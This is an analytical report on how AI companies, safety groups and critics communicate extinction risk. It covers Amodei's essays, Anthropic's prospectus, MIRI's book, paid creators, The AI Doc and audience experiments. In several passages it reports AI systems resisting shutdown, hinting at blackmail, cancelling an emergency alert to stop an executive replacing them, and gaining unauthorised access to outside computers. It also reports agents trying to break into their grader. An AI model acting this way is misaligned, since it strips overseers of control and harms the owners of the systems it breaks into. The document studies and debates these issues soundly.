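By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including some belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to break into the program grading their work. Amodei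 feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Altman and Musk welcomed the proposal. None of the three had agreed to stop training models, since pacing meant taking enough time to make each model safe.

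In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei opens the essay with his hopes of curing disease and says that, with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, finds this frustrating. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he objects that Amodei asserts the good outcome without arguing for it.

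### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares in the United States must file a prospectus, form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission and describe what could go wrong. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026. Six weeks earlier, business reporters had wondered in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would handle the risk of extinction.

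Anthropic warned in its S-1 that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, turned it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company acknowledged that this concern exists "within our organization". It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe caused by AI.

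*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. The length of a risk section is a poor measure of how much it discusses extinction. Most of Anthropic's covers business risks such as the supply of computing power, dependence on a few large customers and opposition to data centres. The second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company whose machines are not generally considered an extinction risk.

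Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them had viewed an individual's personal information. The company found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

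Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

Journalists mostly read the filing as an extraordinary warning, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found it remarkably tame. He thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and tried to sound like a normal company. In his reading, Anthropic's core business strategy is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this. That plan fits badly with the September essay, as Amodei had told the public that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

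### One danger, several readers

Such differences also appear at OpenAI. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) replaced the 2018 Charter's outlook with one centred on how people share AI's power and benefits. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* counts two mentions of AGI in the new document, down from twelve in the Charter. The promise to step aside for a safer project has also gone. According to Euronews (2026), Altman had recently compared AGI to a "ring of power" that drives people to do crazy things, and proposed sharing the technology widely as the solution. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, written for a general audience, describes the company as "optimistic" first and "clear-eyed about the risks" second.

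In June, OpenAI (2026) issued an agenda for policymakers that begins with preventing a few people from gaining too much power. Anthropic has focused on misuse and national security when addressing officials. When Amodei testified to the US Senate in July 2023, two months after signing the extinction statement, he mainly warned that within two or three years AI could help people carry out biological attacks.

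| Reader | Document or setting | How the danger appears |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and recruits | OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A race to AGI that leaves too little time for safety |
| The general public | Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption |
| Policymakers | OpenAI's policy agenda, June 2026 | "AI will introduce new risks", as part of a principle called resilience |
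| Investors | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | "Existential risks to humanity", as one of many things that could hurt the business |
| Business customers | Anthropic's marketing, as Ortutay describes it | Safety as a reason to trust the supplier |

Some differences in how AI companies describe risk to different audiences are innocent, since a senator can do something about laboratory security and an investor wants to know about lawsuits. The accounts would be dishonest only if they contradicted one another. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* makes that charge against Anthropic, saying that the company talks about the dangers of superhuman AI in public but tells government officials little more about them than OpenAI's lobbyists do. Samin tells readers to ask the officials themselves but offers no record of the meetings, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without one.

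### Companies that avoid the word

Other large companies have built successful AI businesses without warning of extinction. At Meta, Yann LeCun dismissed such fears as nonsense. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that superintelligence was in sight and promised everyone a personal one, and he briefly mentioned "novel safety concerns". Meta nonetheless has its own framework for catastrophic cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. The company differs less from its competitors in this framework than in its public statements.

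Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He particularly objected to the suggestion that AI is so frightening that only a few companies should build it. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of these companies and would sell fewer if they slowed down, so its reassurances deserve as much suspicion as Amodei's warnings.

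Microsoft introduced a third way of talking about AI risk in September 2026 with its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy, and requires models to accept being shut down. Readers worried about extinction will recognise the shutdown rule, because such scenarios usually involve a machine that nobody can switch off. The rule also makes sense for a bank that wants to stop a faulty program in the middle of a payment.

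### Danger as advertising

In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that investigates automated decisions and depends largely on foundation grants, published the most developed version of the charge that extinction warnings are marketing. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies. When cigarette executives faced evidence of harm in 1953, they asked for more research, and other industries copied them. He notes that Meta and YouTube still do this when plaintiffs accuse them of designing addictive products. AI executives instead talk about enormous future harms, which in his view makes present harms look small and suggests that only the makers of such a dangerous technology can manage it.

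His evidence is mainly about timing. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. The two open letters followed, and by September von der Leyen was quoting one of them. He also observes that none of the executives who called for a pause actually paused. Musk is the best example, since he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier in the month he called for one.

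Parts of this history are doubtful. Kayser-Bril writes that government documents from before the letters, such as American ones from 2016, never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. But the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raised the possibility that superintelligent machines could leave humans extinct, though it advised that such concerns should have little influence on current policy. Von der Leyen used the extinction statement to speed up the AI Act, which legislators then passed. Her Commission did not propose weakening the Act until November 2025, more than two years after she used the statement. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that they saw the story worked and kept telling it.

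That milder claim is plausible. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that existential risk was for years "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it distinguished the company from its rivals. Quartz read the January essay as partly "a positioning statement". Amodei comes close to agreeing. He has written that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top" and regards it as the way to make a whole industry safer.

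Safety helps sell Anthropic's products, as the company admits, but it is less clear that fear of extinction does. A company can advertise the safety of its products without warning of extinction, and a cautious bank might prefer another supplier because Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has put the chance of catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. The warnings probably help most with recruitment, because people who believe in the danger want to work with others who do.

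### Rules that suit the leaders

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning the shaping of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Critics who share little of Sacks's politics had already made the same complaint. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) considers AI companies' power to decide how they are governed a more immediate danger than AI itself. In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, published in the British newspaper Byline Times, Nafeez Ahmed (2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

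A safety law could burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose it required audits costing each company $10 million a year, an invented figure. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so it took in that much about every 80 minutes. A start-up with annual sales of $20 million would spend half of that on the audits. An exemption for small developers would remove this disadvantage for all but those just large enough to fall under the law, as it would with the licences that Levine and Venkatasubramanian argued over.

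A slowdown raises a different problem because it would affect competition among the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down, and he does not think the industry should regulate itself. Amodei had promised that coordination would give companies more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a shared slowdown does that by keeping competitors in roughly their current positions.

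Anthropic's answer, as Downes (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is that a unilateral pause would achieve very little, because it "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the public deliberation that is missing. This is a real difficulty, but companies that wanted to fix prices could also justify acting together by saying that acting alone achieves little. The proposal for outside evaluators is easier to defend, because Anthropic accepted them before anyone else had to.

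Money complicates the matter further, since Tallinn and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic.

### Fears that came before products

Some people were hearing about extinction long before AI became commercially valuable. Legg was worried before DeepMind existed, and in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Hunter (2026), in *AI*, an opinion article for an Australian website, asks why people are hearing about extinction only now that AI has become commercially valuable, but Altman's post appeared about seven years before there was a chatbot to sell. This makes it unlikely that executives invented the danger to sell chatbots.

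Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016. The paper he cites, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is mostly about mundane accidents, with a cleaning robot as its running example. It says that researchers can discuss accidents usefully without invoking superintelligence. The paper is evidence of an early interest in safety, but little evidence of concern about extinction.

Someone can fear AI for years, discover only later that the fear is good for business, and then use it deliberately. OpenAI was competing for talent from its first day, and Samin argues that it attracted people through its nonprofit structure, just as Anthropic now attracts effective altruists by talking about safety.

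### What the warnings have cost

People sometimes cite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as proof of the company's sincerity. Anthropic refused to permit every lawful military use of its models, ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September.

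Anthropic accepted large political and commercial losses in a dispute over a principle, so it is not willing to say just anything for money. But the principle was about surveillance and weapons, so the dispute offers no direct evidence of what the company thinks about extinction.

The companies' earlier voluntary statements about existential risk reveal slightly more about what their executives believe than a prospectus does, because nothing obliged anyone to make them. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, and the company's directors must sign it, but the law mainly punishes omissions. By October, Anthropic could hardly have left out existential risk. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a similar warning. Lawyers would have advised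 including the risk whether or not the executives believed in it.

The record on legislation is awkward for both sides. In 2022 OpenAI lobbied European officials against treating general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk under the AI Act, as *Time* later revealed. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained several, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He vetoed it. The post on the effective altruists' forum also accuses Anthropic of resisting independent regulatory agencies, whistleblower protections, and enforcement before any harm has occurred. In 2025 Anthropic supported a milder Californian law, SB 53.

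Companies that wanted heavy regulation in order to crush small competitors would have welcomed such bills, so the lobbying counts against the simplest version of the capture argument. It also counts against the companies, because someone who thinks a product has a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody might be expected to accept an imperfect law. The companies may want rules, but only of a kind and at a time they choose, which would fit both facts. Amodei proposed increasingly strict rules during 2026, moving from disclosure in January to audits in June and a speed limit in November, by which time Anthropic had far more to lose than in 2024.

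### Separating belief from strategy

The best evidence of whether AI executives believe their warnings would be private documents that they didn't expect to become public, and a few exist. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed a May 2015 email in which Altman told him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Altman was writing only to Musk, who already shared the fear, so he had little need to persuade him of the danger. But he was also proposing a venture to a rich man, which may have given him a reason to echo Musk's views.

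Lobbying records would help test Samin's accusation. If a company's notes from meetings with officials covered loss of control as fully as its essays do, he would be wrong. Former employees are also useful witnesses, especially those who have sold their shares and so no longer gain from fear of the product or from its success.

The strongest evidence that a company means its warnings would be a sacrifice that helps a competitor. Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders could check this if the company published dates and estimates. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it would have been a strong test, but OpenAI withdrew the promise before anyone could hold the company to it. Embedded evaluators may provide another test. If they report that a finished model is unsafe and the company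 withholds it while a rival releases its own, it will be hard to explain the company's warnings as marketing.

Even good evidence of this kind may not distinguish executives who believe in the risk from those who use it to sell. Altman's email already combined a fear of AI with a wish to control how it arrived and a plan for a new organisation.

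## Videos, a book and a film for the general public

For about a decade, donors who feared extinction from AI tried to convince elites. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants aimed at universities, AI companies and governments, according to an April 2026 Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Between 2024 and 2026, several AI safety groups turned to the general public. They published a book, paid YouTube stars and promoted a documentary, adapting an argument from online forums to catch the attention of people who had not sought it out.

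### Why MIRI turned to the public

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed its plans several times. It first tried to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because it assumed a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on making such machines safe. By the end of 2020 its leaders thought their latest research programme had largely failed.

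MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described public communication and policy change as the institute's "new top priority". Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, had explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024). MIRI had come to think that researchers were very unlikely to learn to control superintelligence in time, and the public had proved more receptive than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Bourgon still thought that policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked worse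 to him.

MIRI argued in its communications strategy that addressing officials alone would not be enough. It said legislators are used to compromise, so they would weaken a ban on superintelligence until it was useless unless they believed the technology would kill their own children. Elected politicians also want to please voters, so MIRI wanted voters to demand a ban. It refused to soften its message, and claimed that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but gave a "watered-down version" in public. If that is true, some public warnings about AI understate the fears of the people who give them.

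The institute thinks that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, and it does not want a permanent ban. This fits Bostrom's definition of existential risk, in which permanent stagnation is also a catastrophe.

One staff member dissented in Bourgon's update. They thought MIRI was better at research than at publicity, and that technical arguments for government scientists and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments for the public.

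### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

MIRI's biggest effort was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. It argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that they are not exaggerating.

Their argument has four steps. Companies grow AI systems rather than craft them, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and nobody specifies what the finished system will try to do. A system made this way will probably end up with aims that its makers did not intend. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more power and resources, so a superintelligence would take control even if it hated no one. Its makers would not get a second attempt, because the first real test of their safety methods would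 be on a machine that could kill them.

Much of the argument depends on the last step. If AI improves gradually, and weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, engineers can learn from accidents, as they did with aircraft. But if a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave, its earlier good behavior is poor evidence of what it will do later. A reader can also find every step likely without sharing the authors' confidence in the conclusion. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, given the ones before it, would put the whole argument at 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which is terrifying but well short of the certainty of "everyone dies".

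MIRI (2025) told potential donors that the book had reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. It did not say how many copies were sold, but said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. The ranking is a doubtful measure of public curiosity because supporters had organised to help. *The AI Doc is coming out March 26*, a 2026 LessWrong post, thanks them and acknowledges that the book might never have made the list without them.

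Yudkowsky and Soares also gave many interviews, which together drew millions of views. Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon endorsed the book. MIRI reported while fundraising that several members of Congress, whom it has not named, had said the book influenced their thinking.

Critics disagreed sharply about the book. Wikipedia's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes David Shariatmadari of the *Guardian*, who found the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cares about the future should read it. In the *New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. The title attracted attention but put some people off. Environmental writer Jeremy Williams had not planned to read the book and called its title hyperbolic in *Book review* (Williams, 2026).

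MIRI can afford to continue. Its December 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a further $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz's gift alone exceeds the $7.1 million MIRI expected to spend in 2025. He was an early investor in Anthropic, whose main business MIRI wants governments to halt.

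The institute has since widened its range of subjects. In 2026 it started AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary service that also covers jobs, robots, privacy and "slop", or low-quality AI-generated material. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) openly says that the service covers these subjects because readers who come for them may then listen to MIRI on the long-term risks. MIRI is as blunt as before about extinction, but it no longer expects everyone to start with that subject.

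### Paying for an audience

ControlAI is a British nonprofit that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, so it paid people who already had audiences to make videos. One sponsored video got 1.6 million views, and an episode of SciShow, a science channel run by the author Hank Green, got 1.8 million. Many of those people would have watched SciShow whatever the subject, so these figures don't measure how many viewers ControlAI persuaded.

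The Future of Life Institute runs a "digital media accelerator", which has funded 30 projects since it began in 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. For eight weeks, the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about novels. At least 60% of what they published during that time had to be about AI's effects on society.

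This rule goes further than the terms of the Horizon and Tarbell fellowships, which leave a fellow's assignments to the host. It sets the subject but not the opinion, and a fellow could follow it without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, a fellow who was born in Kenya and lived in London for most of her adult life, mainly discusses AI and work, and her audience is about 70% women. In San Francisco, she noticed "who is not in the room".

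Some groups advertise directly to the public. In AIGSI × AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, unpaid campaigners report that about 5% of people who see their long Reddit advertisements click on them, roughly ten times the usual rate. They also run a chatbot that argues for taking the risk of extinction seriously. Users who rated its effect on their views put it, on average, nearly halfway up a scale that ended at "completely changed my mind". But these users chose to talk to the chatbot and to rate it, and the campaigners were appealing for funds.

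### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, advised the Frame fellows to avoid the field's vocabulary. He tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die," and finds that they want to hear more.

Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, told the same audience how changing one word in a title drew more viewers to a video. The video was about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot, faced with shutdown, hinted that it might turn to blackmail. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", citing a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It went on to get 10 million views.

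The detail was probably a further test in which an executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. The AI could cancel the emergency alert, and many of the models tested did so. Anthropic called this test "extremely contrived". The word "murder" therefore had some basis in the research, but someone who saw only the title would not learn that the executive was fictional or that researchers had arranged the scene to see how far a model would go.

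In Entman's terms, the new title redefined the problem from a machine that coerces people to one that kills them, while the evidence stayed the same. The example is a single video, as described by its maker, and YouTube's recommendations may have exaggerated the difference. Spartz has since moved from news about the industry towards stories of how superhuman AI might take over, because stories appeal to "the most primal caveman emotion".

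Reaching a wide audience can also soften a message. The critic fromjason writes in *Zebras all the way down* that Green read the 2023 statement on AI risk almost word for word in the SciShow episode but left out "extinction". Without that word, the statement is only a call to make reducing the risk from AI a global priority, and few viewers would object to that. Green leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing views seriously. SciShow's general science audience therefore heard a very different version of the cause than viewers who had come for AI disasters did.

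### Who viewers knew was paying

SciShow appears to have named its sponsor, ControlAI. A hostile commenter called corbin, on a forum that mocks AI enthusiasts, wrote that ControlAI was "definitely credited" in one of Green's videos.

Labels of this kind suit product advertising better than campaigning. Google's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* describes a sponsorship as generally promoting someone's brand, message or product without making it part of the video's content, and an endorsement as a video made for an advertiser that reflects the creator's own opinions or experience. The SciShow episode fits neither description very well, since the sponsor's cause was the subject of the whole episode and Green doubted the most extreme fear behind that cause.

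Grants and fellowships are even harder to disclose. A creator may receive money for eight weeks' work and make a dozen videos, only some of them about AI. A viewer who sees just one would need a note on that video to learn about the funding, just as a reader of a Tarbell fellow's article would need a note on the article.

### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed it with Charlie Tyrell. Roher was about to become a father, and in the film he asks his interviewees whether they would have a child now. He told Engadget that he wanted the film to be a sort of "first date" with AI (*The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*). He explained in Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human* that an apocaloptimist "refuses the binary" between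 a technology that ends the world and one that saves it.

Roher first hears from people who expect catastrophe, including Yudkowsky and Ladish, then from optimists who promise abundance. Next, critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender discuss deepfakes, inequality and other present harms. Roher then meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and ends by urging viewers to act.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, accused the film of false balance, or presenting two positions as equally sound when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), she objected to the film placing the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom she introduced as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. She also wanted viewers to know that Yudkowsky has said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue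 data centre by airstrike, and that Connor Leahy, another interviewee, has proposed a 20-year pause.

The comparison with settled science is weak, because leading AI researchers disagree about the danger. Viewers would still have benefited from the background, especially on Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. The film presents Harris as standing between the two camps and ends with his call to action. Weiss-Blatt points out that his organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk community". Harris also approached the producers after the release of ChatGPT, and one of his talks persuaded them to make a film about AI.

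Weiss-Blatt identifies three false or misleading claims in the film.

| Claim in the film | Weiss-Blatt's objection | How well the objection holds |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model learned to blackmail "on its own" (Ladish) | Researchers tried hundreds of prompts and pressed the model until it did so | Well. Nobody ordered the blackmail, but viewers needed to know how artificial the test was |
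| Selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI (Leahy) | Consumer, privacy, employment and discrimination laws already cover AI | Partly. Most of these laws govern how people use AI, not how companies develop it |
| Data centres could leave people without drinking water (Karen Hao, a journalist) | In one dry Arizona county, they used 905 million gallons in a year and golf courses 29 billion | Partly. A county total can hide a local shortage |

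Hao's claim is about a present harm, so the film's lack of checking did not favour only those who fear extinction. Bender, who appears in the film, and the journalist Decca Muldowney call it "hype of the doomer-booster variety" in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026). They argue that the pessimists and the optimists both exaggerate what AI can do, and that Roher let each group sway him in turn. They prefer *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary about AI's history, labour practices and environmental damage for which Bender also gave an interview. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) calls Roher's film an "unproductive both-sides documentary".

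Daniel Kwan, one of the film's producers, told its distributor, Focus Features, in *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc* that the producers wanted "a broad spectrum of voices" so that viewers could see where the speakers agree. He also said that the film does not tell people what to do, which is hard to reconcile with its ending.

Zvi Mowshowitz defended the film more directly. In *Movie Review*, he notes that both Rob Bensinger of MIRI and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, praised it. He thinks Roher was right to let everyone speak, because viewers could then see that the optimists offered almost no argument beyond the past benefits of technology. But he accepts the economist Robin Hanson's point that there are better arguments against the extinction risk, which nobody in the film made. Viewers cannot tell from Roher's interviews whether a side lacks good arguments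 or whether the people interviewed failed to make them. Praise from both camps also does not address the complaint about Harris's funding.

Two MIRI staff appear in the film, but MIRI did not make it. MIRI still asked supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend so that more cinemas would show it, and offered possible financial help to anyone who wanted to buy out a screening. The film team told MIRI that it had sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days, more than an average documentary sells in its entire run. The film earned $1.27 million in the United States, half of it on the opening weekend, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*. Its cinema audience was therefore less than a twentieth the size of the SciShow episode's, though ticket buyers spent far longer watching.

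### A ban that many people could support

The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement of October 2025 appeals to a large public in a different way. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement on safety and public support, and neither condition depends on a view about future generations. Its short introduction lists extinction last, after worries that start with people becoming economically obsolete and include lost freedom and threats to national security.

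Prince Harry and Bannon could sign it for different reasons, as could a trade unionist worried about jobs or a religious believer who thinks people should not make their own successors. The public condition also appeals to anyone who resents a few companies deciding for everyone. By 12 November, ControlAI (2025) was reporting more than 100,000 signatures, about three-quarters of the present total, so most people who signed did so in the first three weeks.

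In its own campaign, ControlAI seeks support for a narrower statement that explicitly acknowledges the threat of extinction. The same month, it announced that Lord Goldsmith had become the 90th British politician to back the statement. The support of these 90 politicians is stronger evidence of belief in that danger than thousands of names under the broader text.

The institute later went further in this direction with a declaration of priorities for AI policy, under headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". Bannon, Bernie Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and labour unions endorsed it. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that such allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. They make a campaign larger and protect it from accusations of partisanship, but they may leave once it moves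 from demanding accountability to demanding a worldwide halt.

### The industry's influencers

People close to the industry have responded by criticizing those who give the warnings. David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That does not show that the book caused the attack, and the book proposes a treaty, not violence by individuals. But campaigners who tell millions of people that a few companies are about to kill them have reason to say often that they are not calling for violence.

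Others have hired influencers too. In the spring of 2026, WIRED revealed that the nonprofit Build American AI was paying for posts on Instagram. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI*, a copy of the article, links the group to Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund whose supporters include technology figures affiliated with OpenAI and Palantir. In front of an American flag, lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle told her 1.4 million followers that AI lets her focus on what matters most and that the country should invest in American-made AI.

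The campaign also encouraged influencers to talk about China. According to International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, they could describe Chinese progress as a danger to American jobs, data privacy and national security. Critics also blame American companies for present harms to jobs and privacy. Build American AI blamed China instead and offered more American AI as the remedy. Someone persuaded by this would see little reason to support a pause, even if they had never heard an argument about extinction.

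Strahle marked her post as an advertisement but did not name who had paid for it. Two influencers who write about motherhood did the same, according to WIRED text republished by Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology firms. Followers can usually guess who pays for a shampoo advertisement, but a post about national policy names no product that would identify the sponsor. ControlAI's sponsorship was more open because it was credited, although the safety groups' grants to creators should be judged by the same standard.

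Merve Hickok, president of the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the Post that the money on both sides has polarised the field. Politicians now treat AI safety as a cause to embrace or resist, she said, when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention.

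## What experiments show about how audiences respond

Safety groups and AI companies both pay for public messaging and assume that it works. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have tested messages about AI risk on more than 15,000 people. They wanted to know whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, and whether it moves anyone to act.

### The distraction hypothesis and a reply

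A June 2023 *Nature* editorial stated the distraction hypothesis in its headline, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In passages that Price quotes, the editors compared warnings of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand" that hides the real issues. They also wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

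Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case that year in *Scientific American*, under a headline that dismissed "end-of-humanity hype". In Hoes and Gilardi's summary, critics say that talk of what AI might one day do diverts attention from harms already demonstrated and serves AI companies' interests. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a company might profit from talk of extinction even if the public stayed just as worried about bias.

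Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* that the distraction would occur because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, feared that money and legislators' time would be diverted too. But even if attention is limited, a new worry about AI need not take attention from other worries about AI. Someone who starts reading about extinction may read less about biased hiring software, or may instead read less about an unrelated subject such as football.

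Price, who wants regulators to deal with both kinds of risk, replied that decisions made now can restrict people's later choices. He accepts that time and money are finite, but thinks this is a reason for the two groups of researchers to work together. He also argues that a worse disaster needs less proof. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent, but an emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is so dangerous, and Price thinks the risk of extinction should be treated like the risk of a heart attack.

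One objection is that such a rule would let anyone stop anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price agrees that this is a problem when the probability is tiny, but says that experts do not give tiny probabilities for an AI disaster. However, the rule cannot show that present harms keep their place on the agenda once extinction is added, because that is an empirical question.

### Three experiments with headlines

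Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis in three studies in 2024, with 10,800 people from an online survey panel. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered their hypotheses for all three studies before collecting the data.

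In each study, three groups read five headlines with the opening lines of the articles. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about present harms (which Hoes and Gilardi call "immediate risks") and the third's about benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

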